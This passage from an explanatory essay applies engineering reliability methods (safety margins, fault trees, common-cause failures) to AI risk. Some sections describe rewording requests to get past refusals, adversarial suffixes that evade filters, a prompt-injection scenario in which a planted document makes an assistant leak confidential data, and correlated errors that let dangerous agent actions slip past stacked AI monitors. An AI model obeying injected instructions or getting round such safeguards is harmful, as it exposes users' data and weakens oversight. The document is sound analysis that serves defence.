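Using wind-tunnel data and New York weather records, LeMessurier calculated that a storm strong enough to break the weakest joint, on the thirtieth floor, would come once in 16 years on average. He expected that joint's failure to bring down the whole tower. A 1 in 16 chance each year is about 2,000 times the current American limit for an ordinary building, and amounts to 48% over ten years. A 410-ton concrete block at the top, which moved on springs to reduce swaying, would lower the yearly chance to 1 in 55, but it needed electricity, and a storm could cut the power. Welders reinforced the joints at night during the second half of 1978, without the public knowing of the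 danger.

Later work casts doubt on the 1 in 16 figure. Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019), in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, modelled a similar tower using modern wind-tunnel data, with pressures recorded at hundreds of points a thousand times a second. They found that corner winds put 20 to 30% less demand on the braces than face winds. Duthinh, in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, then used the original wind-tunnel report to explain the alarm. LeMessurier appears to have treated a corner wind as two full face winds peaking at the same moment, which doubles the force in some braces. The peaks rarely coincide, and under the American standard of 2017, designers combine the two winds at 75% of their separate values.

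NIST's *Blown Away*, Duthinh's account for general readers, concludes that a tower safely designed for face winds would also have been safe in corner winds, so the repairs would have been unnecessary. That conclusion depends on the tower having been safe in face winds, and Park and colleagues did not establish that the actual bolts were strong enough for them. They lacked a complete set of blueprints, so they chose their own sizes for the steel members, and they modelled the tower on open ground without neighbouring skyscrapers. They also gave no new probability of collapse.

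ASCE's *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp Tower* (2025), a review of a new book on the case, still repeats the 1 in 16 figure without mentioning the reassessment, and Zamalloa-Chion lists it beside the building-code targets as an example of an unacceptable risk. The figure is better understood as one engineer's calculation, made in an emergency with the computers of 1978. If LeMessurier was right, a human error had made the tower thousands of times more dangerous than the code intended, but if Duthinh is right, the error was in the calculation that caused the alarm. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It* puts much of the blame on a fragmented building process in which nobody told LeMessurier about the bolts, a kind of failure that no reliability index accounts for.

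### Why software lacks a natural margin

Safety margins rely on structures behaving smoothly. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will also hold one of 39 tonnes, and engineers who have loaded it with 60 tonnes can be more confident about 40. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this reasoning needs continuity and an identifiable stress that engineers can increase, and that software normally lacks both. Software fails when particular combinations of events trigger faults in its design. A payroll program may work for every date except 29 February, and testing it with a million employees instead of a thousand won't reveal the fault.

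Engineers also use margins to cover mistakes in their theories, by treating whatever they have left out as if it were extra load. Littlewood and Strigini saw no good equivalent for software. Programmers can overload a computer with work to see whether it crashes, but they regarded this mainly as a way to find bugs and thought it gave little evidence of how dependable the software would be in normal use.

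They were writing about conventional programs. A neural network, the kind of program behind language models, is smoother in one respect, because a small enough change in its numerical input produces only a small change in the probabilities it computes. This offers limited protection, because the change may have to be extremely small, and a person typing a request can't make arbitrarily small changes. If changing one word of the request changes the first word of the reply, the rest of the reply may change too. For example, rewording a harmful request can turn a refusal into an answer.

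A developer can still add margins to parts of an AI system. If a filter gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100 and the developer believes that requests scoring above 60 are dangerous, the developer can block everything above 40. This protects against small errors in the score, but it also blocks more harmless requests. A dangerous request that the filter scores at 5 would still get through.

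### Certified distances for images and text

The closest mathematical counterpart to a structural margin comes from image recognition research. Attackers can make a program mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that people don't notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, 2019) showed how to guarantee that no change below a certain size would alter the label.

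Their method adds random noise to many copies of the image, asks the program to label each copy, and takes the most common label as the answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label has probability *p*₁ and the runner-up has probability *p*₂. The answer then stays the same for any change to the image smaller than the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

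Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, much as the reliability index does. If σ is 0.5 and the program labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat" and 1% "dog", the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16.

The method measures a change to a picture by squaring the change in each colour value of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A radius of 1.16 covers very faint changes spread across the whole picture, which people fail to notice, but it does not cover turning even a single pixel from black to white, which is a change of 1.73.

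The guarantees are real but far weaker than those engineers expect of a building. Even against tiny changes, within a radius of 0.5, the 2019 method could certify correct labels for only 49% of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. By 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had raised this to 71%, using a second program to remove the noise before labelling.

Text poses a more basic problem because it has no natural measure of distance. "Take two tablets a day" and "take ten tablets a day" differ by one word, but the difference could kill someone. Two requests for the same dangerous recipe may have no words in common. The number of changed words is therefore a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, and measuring meaning requires another AI model, which can also make mistakes.

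Researchers have nevertheless certified some narrow properties. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Aounon Kumar and colleagues considered an attacker who adds meaningless text to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. Their defence removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a fixed number, and runs the filter on every shortened version. If the attacker added no more than that number of tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so a filter that flags the original is certain to catch the disguised one. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who reword the request.

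### Capability buffers

AI companies have also used margins to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 both named dangerous abilities, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, that would call for extra protection. Tests were supposed to give a warning before a model developed these abilities, and the gap between the capability level that triggers the warning and the dangerous level is a capability buffer.

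The buffer had to be large enough to cover progress between tests. Anthropic planned to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in method. Google DeepMind aimed to retest after every sixfold increase. Later versions of these policies described the buffer in words. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic assessed whether a model's abilities were "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used an "alert threshold" to signal that a model might reach the dangerous level before the next tests.

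The arithmetic of structural design can also be used to choose the size of the buffer between a warning level and a dangerous level of AI capability. Suppose a developer expects its model to gain 8 points on a test of dangerous skills before the next round of testing, with a standard deviation of 5, and the test's own error also has a standard deviation of 5. If the warning level is 20 points below the dangerous one, a model that has just avoided a warning should still be 12 points short of danger at the next test. Dividing those 12 points by the combined standard deviation of about 7 gives an index of 1.7, which means the chance that the model has already passed the dangerous level by then is about 4.5%. Raising the index to 3, the figure used for American buildings, would take a buffer of 29 points.

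The numbers in this example are invented, and a developer would struggle to replace them with real ones. Structural engineers estimated their deviations from tests of steel beams and decades of weather records, whereas a developer has only a handful of earlier models, built with methods that kept changing. A new way of prompting a model can also reveal abilities that previous tests missed. The developer would have to choose much of the buffer by judgement, as engineers once chose the factor of 5/3. According to NIST's history, judgement works well when technology changes slowly enough for people to learn from experience.

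## Fault trees and event trees: building an accident's probability from its parts

A beam fails when the load on it exceeds its strength, so a single safety margin can protect it. A refinery or a reactor has thousands of parts, and a serious accident usually takes several failures in combination. Such an accident may never have happened, so engineers can't estimate its probability from past cases. But they can often count failures of the parts, because valves stick and alarms break somewhere every week. Probabilistic risk assessment combines the probabilities of these failures into the probability of the accident.

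A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from an accident to its causes, while an event tree is one that works forwards from something going wrong to the possible outcomes.

### An overfilled petrol tank

Suppose a depot fills a petrol tank 100 times a year, and its engineers want to know the chance that the tank will overflow and the vapour explode. A worker watches a level gauge and stops the pump when the tank is full. If the level rises too far, a separate switch should stop the pump automatically.

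The fault tree begins with the overflow. It happens only if the pump runs too long and the cut-off fails, so engineers join these two events with an AND gate. The pump runs too long if the gauge sticks or the worker misses a correct reading, so these go under an OR gate. The engineers stop when they reach events for which they have data.

If the events are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate adds them and subtracts the chance that both happen, which the sum would otherwise count twice:

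P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The subtraction hardly matters when the probabilities are small. Suppose that on each fill the gauge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking, the worker has a 2 in 1,000 chance of missing the reading, and the cut-off has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. The chance of an overflow is (0.001 + 0.002) × 0.01 = 0.00003 per fill, or about 0.003 a year.

The event tree then starts from the spill. A gas alarm should alert the staff in time to contain it, and the alarm works nine times out of ten. If the alarm fails, a spark ignites the vapour one time in five.

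| After an overflow | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm works and staff contain the spill | 0.003 × 0.9 | 0.0027 |
| The alarm fails and the vapour disperses | 0.003 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.00024 |
| The alarm fails and the vapour explodes | 0.003 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.00006 |

The engineers should therefore expect an explosion about once in 17,000 years, as long as no single event, such as a power cut, can disable both the cut-off and the alarm.

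Engineers also use the fault tree to decide what to improve. They look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident. This tree has two: a stuck gauge with a failed cut-off, and an inattentive worker with a failed cut-off. Because the cut-off appears in both, halving its failure rate would halve the risk of an explosion. Halving the gauge's failure rate would reduce the risk by only a sixth.

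### How uncertain inputs affect the answer

The explosion estimate depends on four uncertain probabilities: that the pump runs too long, that the cut-off fails, that the alarm fails and that the vapour ignites. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that each true value is within a factor of three of their estimate, and that their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined factor is 3^√4, or 9. The 90% range is then from about 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 1,900 a year.

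For more complicated trees, engineers use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the answer, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the answers spread. For the tank, the average answer would be about 1 in 6,800 a year, 2.4 times the central estimate, because very high values raise an average more than very low ones reduce it. Wider ranges therefore raise the average risk, even if every best guess stays the same.

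The errors may also have a common source. If one over-optimistic engineer supplied all four estimates, the errors wouldn't cancel. In the extreme case, all four estimates are off by a factor of 3 in the same direction, so the combined estimate is off by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, and the range runs from 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 200.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed two American reactors of different types. The team estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and found that most meltdowns would kill few people. According to the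 executive summary, the chance of a hundred reactors causing an accident that killed a thousand people was about the same as the chance of meteorites killing that many.

The study put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at about a factor of five in either direction. That is narrower than the ninefold range for the petrol tank, although a reactor is far more complicated and some of its accidents had never happened. In 1978 a review panel chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the ranges around them were certainly too narrow. The panel blamed sparse data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty across the steps of the calculation. It still thought the method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of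 the executive summary.

Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had by then run for roughly 450 reactor-years, so at the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a meltdown was only about 2%. One accident can't refute the estimate, but it does make the estimate look low. The study had done better at identifying which accidents to worry about. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, while Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and the operators misunderstood what was happening.

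### What the method needs

To estimate an accident's probability correctly, a risk assessment needs a complete list of the ways the system can fail, data on each part, and a design that stays the same long enough for the data to apply.

Leaving a cause off the list amounts to giving it a probability of zero. If the depot's engineers overlooked a cause of explosions with a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year, the true risk would be more than four times their estimate. Uncertainty ranges on the other inputs would not account for the missing cause.

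AI systems meet these conditions badly. One problem is the lack of a complete list. Another, which *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out, is that a general-purpose model has no equivalent of a power grid's generators, transformers and circuit breakers, whose separate failure rates engineers can combine. Researchers have not managed to divide neural networks into parts like these. Developers also keep retraining and replacing their models, so a failure rate measured on one version may be wrong for the next. Wisakanto and colleagues write that, for a traditional risk assessor, modelling such a system is like modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

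### A version for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues therefore start from a general classification of AI hazards instead of a list of parts. It has four main categories:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows about, such as biochemistry.
- Affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as use the internet.
- Impact domains are where the harm would occur, such as people's privacy or the power supply.

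For each entry in the categories, assessors ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They also look at pairs of entries, since a capability may be dangerous only in combination with a particular affordance. They consider harm from tasks the system does well, not just from its mistakes.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant adds outside documents to the collection it consults when answering questions. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asks a routine question, the assistant retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider. The relevant capability is managing documents without supervision, and the impact domain is privacy and security. The assistant is competent at finding and sending the right files but not at distinguishing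 information from instructions.

Assessors use an event tree to trace this path forwards, from the document's arrival to the leak. They use a fault tree to work backwards from the leak, and may find other causes, such as an employee accidentally asking the assistant to send the wrong file.

Assessors then estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose that at a particular company there is a 20% chance each year that someone plants such a document, a 20% chance that the assistant retrieves it, a 10% chance that it obeys and a 10% chance that the leak costs at least $10 million. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 2,500 chance each year of a leak that costly happening this way. Test results can inform the individual estimates. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, assessors could treat that as partial evidence of how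 often an attacker would.

Assessors record a probability band, in this case from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, rather than the figure of 1 in 2,500. They also place the harm in one of six severity bands. The lowest starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and the highest at 500 million deaths. A table converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9, which is 2 for this leak.

If 1,000 companies use the assistant and their leaks are independent, the chance of at least one such leak in a year is 33%, which raises the risk level to 4. One poisoned web page might instead reach all 1,000 companies at once and cost them $10 billion. That would also be a level 4 risk if its probability were only 1 in 5,000.

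Broad bands suit the quality of the evidence, and the method requires assessors to write down their assumptions. But the method's summary report gives the highest risk level found in each category instead of adding the risks together, as a fault tree would. A hundred separate scenarios at level 3 would still produce a 3, even though the chance of at least one of them happening would be far higher than the chance of any single scenario.

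The paper's own reference scale also shows how hard it is to judge small probabilities. It gives everyday examples to help assessors choose a band. It places rolling a double six three times in a row between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the true probability is 1 in 46,656. It also ranks four of a kind in poker as rarer than a straight flush, when the reverse is true.

### Scenarios and Bayesian networks

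In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model AI risks. Their report compares two approaches meant to give more exact figures than risk bands.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate risk from a set of representative scenarios. Analysts break each scenario into steps, then estimate how often the sequence starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm it would do.

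The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show how some uncertain quantities influence others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends such networks for judging whether AI has raised the risk of cyberattack above an agreed limit. The quantities could include a model's skill at writing malicious software and the strength of the victim's defences. Each has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values its influences can take.

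A network can show that several steps depend on the same underlying cause. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the attacker's AI model is equally likely to be good or bad at hacking. A good model succeeds at each step 80% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, so the average is 45%. Multiplying that average across the four steps, as if they were independent, gives the attack a 4% chance of success. But a good model completes all four steps 41% of the time and a bad one almost never, so the true chance is about 20%, five times higher. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, although AI capabilities tend to improve together.

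A network also lets modellers update their estimates with new evidence. If the model in this example fails a test of the first step, the probability that it is good at hacking falls from 50% to 18%, and the computer revises every estimate that depends on it. Modellers can combine opinion and data in a similar way, by treating an expert's estimate as the result of a small experiment. If an expert puts a step's success rate at 20%, and the modellers give this opinion the weight of ten trials, it counts as two successes in ten. If attackers later succeed in five of ten real attempts, the combined estimate is seven in twenty, or 35%.

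But the tables grow quickly. A quantity with ten yes-or-no influences needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it has trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

Workshop participants broadly agreed that the field will need several models, because different decisions call for different ones. A detailed scenario can help a company find the step where a safeguard would help most, while a simpler model may be better for judging whether a risk has crossed a limit. The approaches can overlap, since a scenario's steps can form a Bayesian network.

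### A model of AI-assisted cyberattack

The most detailed published example does exactly that. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they calculated the expected damage per year:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

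Murray and colleagues estimated the chance of success by dividing each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. An attacker has to get through every step, so the steps work like an AND gate. The model uses an OR gate where any one of several techniques would do. They first estimated the damage attackers would cause without useful help from AI, drawing on police reports, security companies and past cases. Such data is patchy because criminals seldom publicise failed attacks and victims often don't disclose successful ones.

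There are no records of how AI changes these numbers, so the estimates had to come from experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They considered only one of the scenarios, a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock the files of a small or medium-sized business and demand payment. The experts looked at problems from two standard hacking tests and estimated how an AI able to solve each problem would change each part of the attack. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. Each expert had to give about 50 sets of estimates for this scenario alone.

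A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' answers. Each run picked one expert at random and drew every input from that expert's ranges, so the results preserved the disagreements between experts instead of averaging them out.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The results were so skewed that the average damage was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values, so a minority of very high estimates largely determined the average.

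Some experts who disagreed with most of their colleagues hardly widened their ranges to reflect this. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group average varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert apparently overlooked the starting figure for attacks without AI and gave an estimate for attacks with AI that was only a third of it.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts. They tested this substitute on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the humans' estimate of how much AI would increase the total damage was more than ten times the model's.

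The AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's reasoning was that unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the apparent fall in risk came from the method, because the model also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, and narrowing the range of a skewed distribution lowers its average, as it would for the petrol tank.

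The model also leaves out improvements in defence and assumes that attackers can use all of the AI's abilities despite any safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The figures are out of date because AI has become much better at hacking since October 2025.

### How far to trust the numbers

There are no past AI catastrophes to check a risk model's overall estimate against, so Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual steps. For example, researchers could give some novice hackers access to an AI model, compare them with others who work without it, and see whether the difference matches the risk model's estimate. This would improve some of the inputs, but it couldn't reveal a scenario that the risk model had left out.

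Comparisons between safeguards are more reliable than estimates of total risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same safeguards in the same order. For the petrol tank, halving the cut-off's failure rate reduces the risk more than halving the gauge's, whatever the values of the other inputs, because every route to an overflow requires the cut-off to fail. But deciding whether a better cut-off is worth its price requires an estimate of the total risk. If the chance of an explosion could be anywhere from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1.4 million a year, the same device could be a bargain or a waste of money.

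Defenders of numerical models reply that people who avoid numbers are just as uncertain, but less open about it. A developer who calls a risk "very low" must also have assumed something about how many people will attempt an attack and how often they will succeed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that predictions using words such as "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong, and so do less to improve the next estimate. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing figures will show experts exactly where they disagree. Their study supports this, tracing most of the disagreement to quantities and much less to the chance of success.

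This is a good reason to publish the calculations, but it doesn't make the totals accurate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) says that precise numerical methods are not always feasible or appropriate. Jackson and colleagues report that it favours firm guarantees against unacceptable outcomes and probabilities for other risks. Aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic is an example of such a guarantee.

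The workshop report also warns that many current estimates may be lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. Such an estimate can still show that a system is too dangerous if its probabilities are sound and their total exceeds a limit, since adding the missing scenarios can't lower the total. But a total below the limit doesn't show that the system is safe, because the missing scenarios could push it above the limit.

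## Backup layers and why they fail together

The explosion estimate for the petrol tank was based on the assumption that no single event, such as a power cut, could disable both the cut-off and the alarm. Engineers add backups wherever they can't make one device reliable enough. How much a backup helps depends mostly on whether it fails at the same times as the device it backs up.

### How ordinary parts produce very small probabilities

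A protective device is idle most of the time, so engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed. Suppose a reactor has two shutdown channels, each with its own sensor and switch, and either can stop the reactor alone. Each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands. A third such channel would reduce that to once in a billion, even though each channel still fails once in 1,000.

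Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a technician miscalibrating both sensors on the same morning. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they call the 5% the beta factor. The chance that both channels fail then has two parts:

- Shared causes contribute 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million.
- Separate causes contribute (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 0.9 in a million.

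The pair therefore fails about 51 times in a million demands, instead of the one failure expected if the channels were fully independent. About 50 of those failures come from the shared cause, and 0.9 come from both channels failing independently. A third channel exposed to the same shared cause would prevent nearly all of the 0.9 but none of the 50. Halving the beta factor, the fraction of a channel's failures that come from the shared cause, would almost halve the total, so an engineer who can fund only one improvement should usually make the two channels less alike.

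*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, lists ways to keep backups from failing together. Two channels can measure different physical quantities, use different technologies and signal paths, act in different ways and draw on different power sources. Engineers also put channels in separate rooms, so that a fire reaches only one, and buy parts from different makers, so that a bad batch affects only one. Some backups are passive, such as a tank that drains by gravity instead of a pump. Each precaution works only against particular causes of failure. For example, separate rooms don't help if both channels have the same design fault, and buying from different makers doesn't help if a flood reaches both channels.

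### One flood at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut all six external power supplies to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The three running reactors shut down automatically. As the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes, the emergency diesel generators started within about a minute, and cooling continued normally.

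A tsunami reached the plant about 41 minutes after the earthquake. IChemE's *Fukushima Daiichi Incident Summary* puts its height at 15 metres. The water damaged pumps, switchboards, batteries and diesel generators. Five of the six reactor units lost their main power within five minutes, and three of those lost battery power soon afterwards. All three reactors that had been running melted down within three days. Japan's nuclear regulator later compared when equipment in Unit 1 lost voltage with when the water arrived, and concluded that flooding had disabled one of the unit's emergency power systems.

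The batteries and generators could break down independently, but a flood could disable them together. Suppose a plant has ten generators and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If those failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in 100 billion billion attempts. But if a flood high enough to disable all ten comes once in 1,000 years, the plant will lose them all about that often, and adding an eleventh generator in the same basement would not help.

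One generator at Unit 6 survived because it stood above the flood and was cooled by air, and it supplied Units 5 and 6. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a backup that cools the reactor by letting steam rise, condense and flow back, and so should have needed little power. But its valves depended on electrical controls, and when the power failed, the control logic shut them. The operators at first assumed the condenser was working, because the flood had also cut power to their instruments.

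### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Extra copies of a program don't protect against its bugs, because every copy has the same bugs. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The calculations behind it assumed that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

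Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. After the programs passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran them on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

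Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. At those rates, if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

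This can happen even if the programmers don't influence each other. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs overall, so if their failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs. But both fail on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the hard inputs, so they fail together once in 10,000 inputs overall, a hundred times more often.

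Defenders of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), replied that the experiment had tested a "casual programming process" and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They cited a UCLA study of six programs in which developers found only one identical pair among 82 faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had measured how often the UCLA programs failed together, and that different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They added that a NASA study of 20 programs, written by a method close to UCLA's, had also found that failures were not independent.

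Knight and Leveson's figures also support a more moderate case for voting. When three of the 27 programs voted, they failed about 40 times in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million. Voting made the software roughly 18 times more reliable, which may be well worth the cost, but assuming independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 40. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on the method to meet aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which nobody had shown it could do.

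Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used three programming languages and 23 language models from several companies, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the trial cases. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

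Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. One bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the original average, and any two better programs could outvote it, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. Two programs that share a mistake also outvote a third that is right, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

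Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, the figure was only 24%. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program has to accept. This is a bad sign for rare harms, because a backup is most likely to be needed on unusual inputs.

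### How alike are language models' mistakes?

Language models' errors overlap in a similar way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

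Models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even from different companies. Shared training data is a likely cause, since developers draw on much of the same public text, but this is hard to test because many companies don't disclose what they use. Models sold under different brands may also be the same model. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

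Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025). But Nogueira and colleagues found that in programming, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The studies used different tasks and measures, so capability may increase the overlap in some kinds of work and reduce it in others.

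These overlaps matter when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, and the markers favoured models that made mistakes like their own. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

Adding more models to the panel helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r* (0 if unrelated, 1 if they always err on the same questions), the panel is worth this many independent judges:

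effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when less than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli's questions included many on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But the same pattern appears where the right answer is clearer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

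Forecasting errors can also be compared, because the outcomes eventually become known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

### Layers around a language model

AI companies often protect a language model with several layers. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, put one filter on what users send and another on what the model replies, and sometimes have a second model judge the result. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that stacking layers adds no protection if they all fail under the same conditions.

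Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often this happens with safeguards for AI agents. Yang tested 560 actions that a safeguard should block, such as deleting a company's database. Several language models, including three of Anthropic's Claude models, judged each action, as did a conventional program that compares actions with 174 fixed patterns. The table shows how many of the 560 actions got past each combination of safeguards, counting a referral to a human as a block.

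| Safeguards | Missed if independent | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku alone | – | 59 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 6 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 1 | 26 |
| Fixed rules alone | – | 75 |
| Fixed rules and Claude Haiku | 8 | 9 |
| Fixed rules and Claude Opus | 8 | 7 |

Opus and Haiku each missed 59 actions (10.5%) when used alone. If their errors were unrelated, adding Opus to Haiku should have removed about nine-tenths of Haiku's misses, but it removed only half. The third judge caught three of the remaining 29. The fixed rules were less accurate than either judge, but combining them with one judge worked far better than combining the two judges.

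When two safeguards each miss a fraction *p* of dangerous cases and their errors have correlation *r*, the fraction that both miss is:

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

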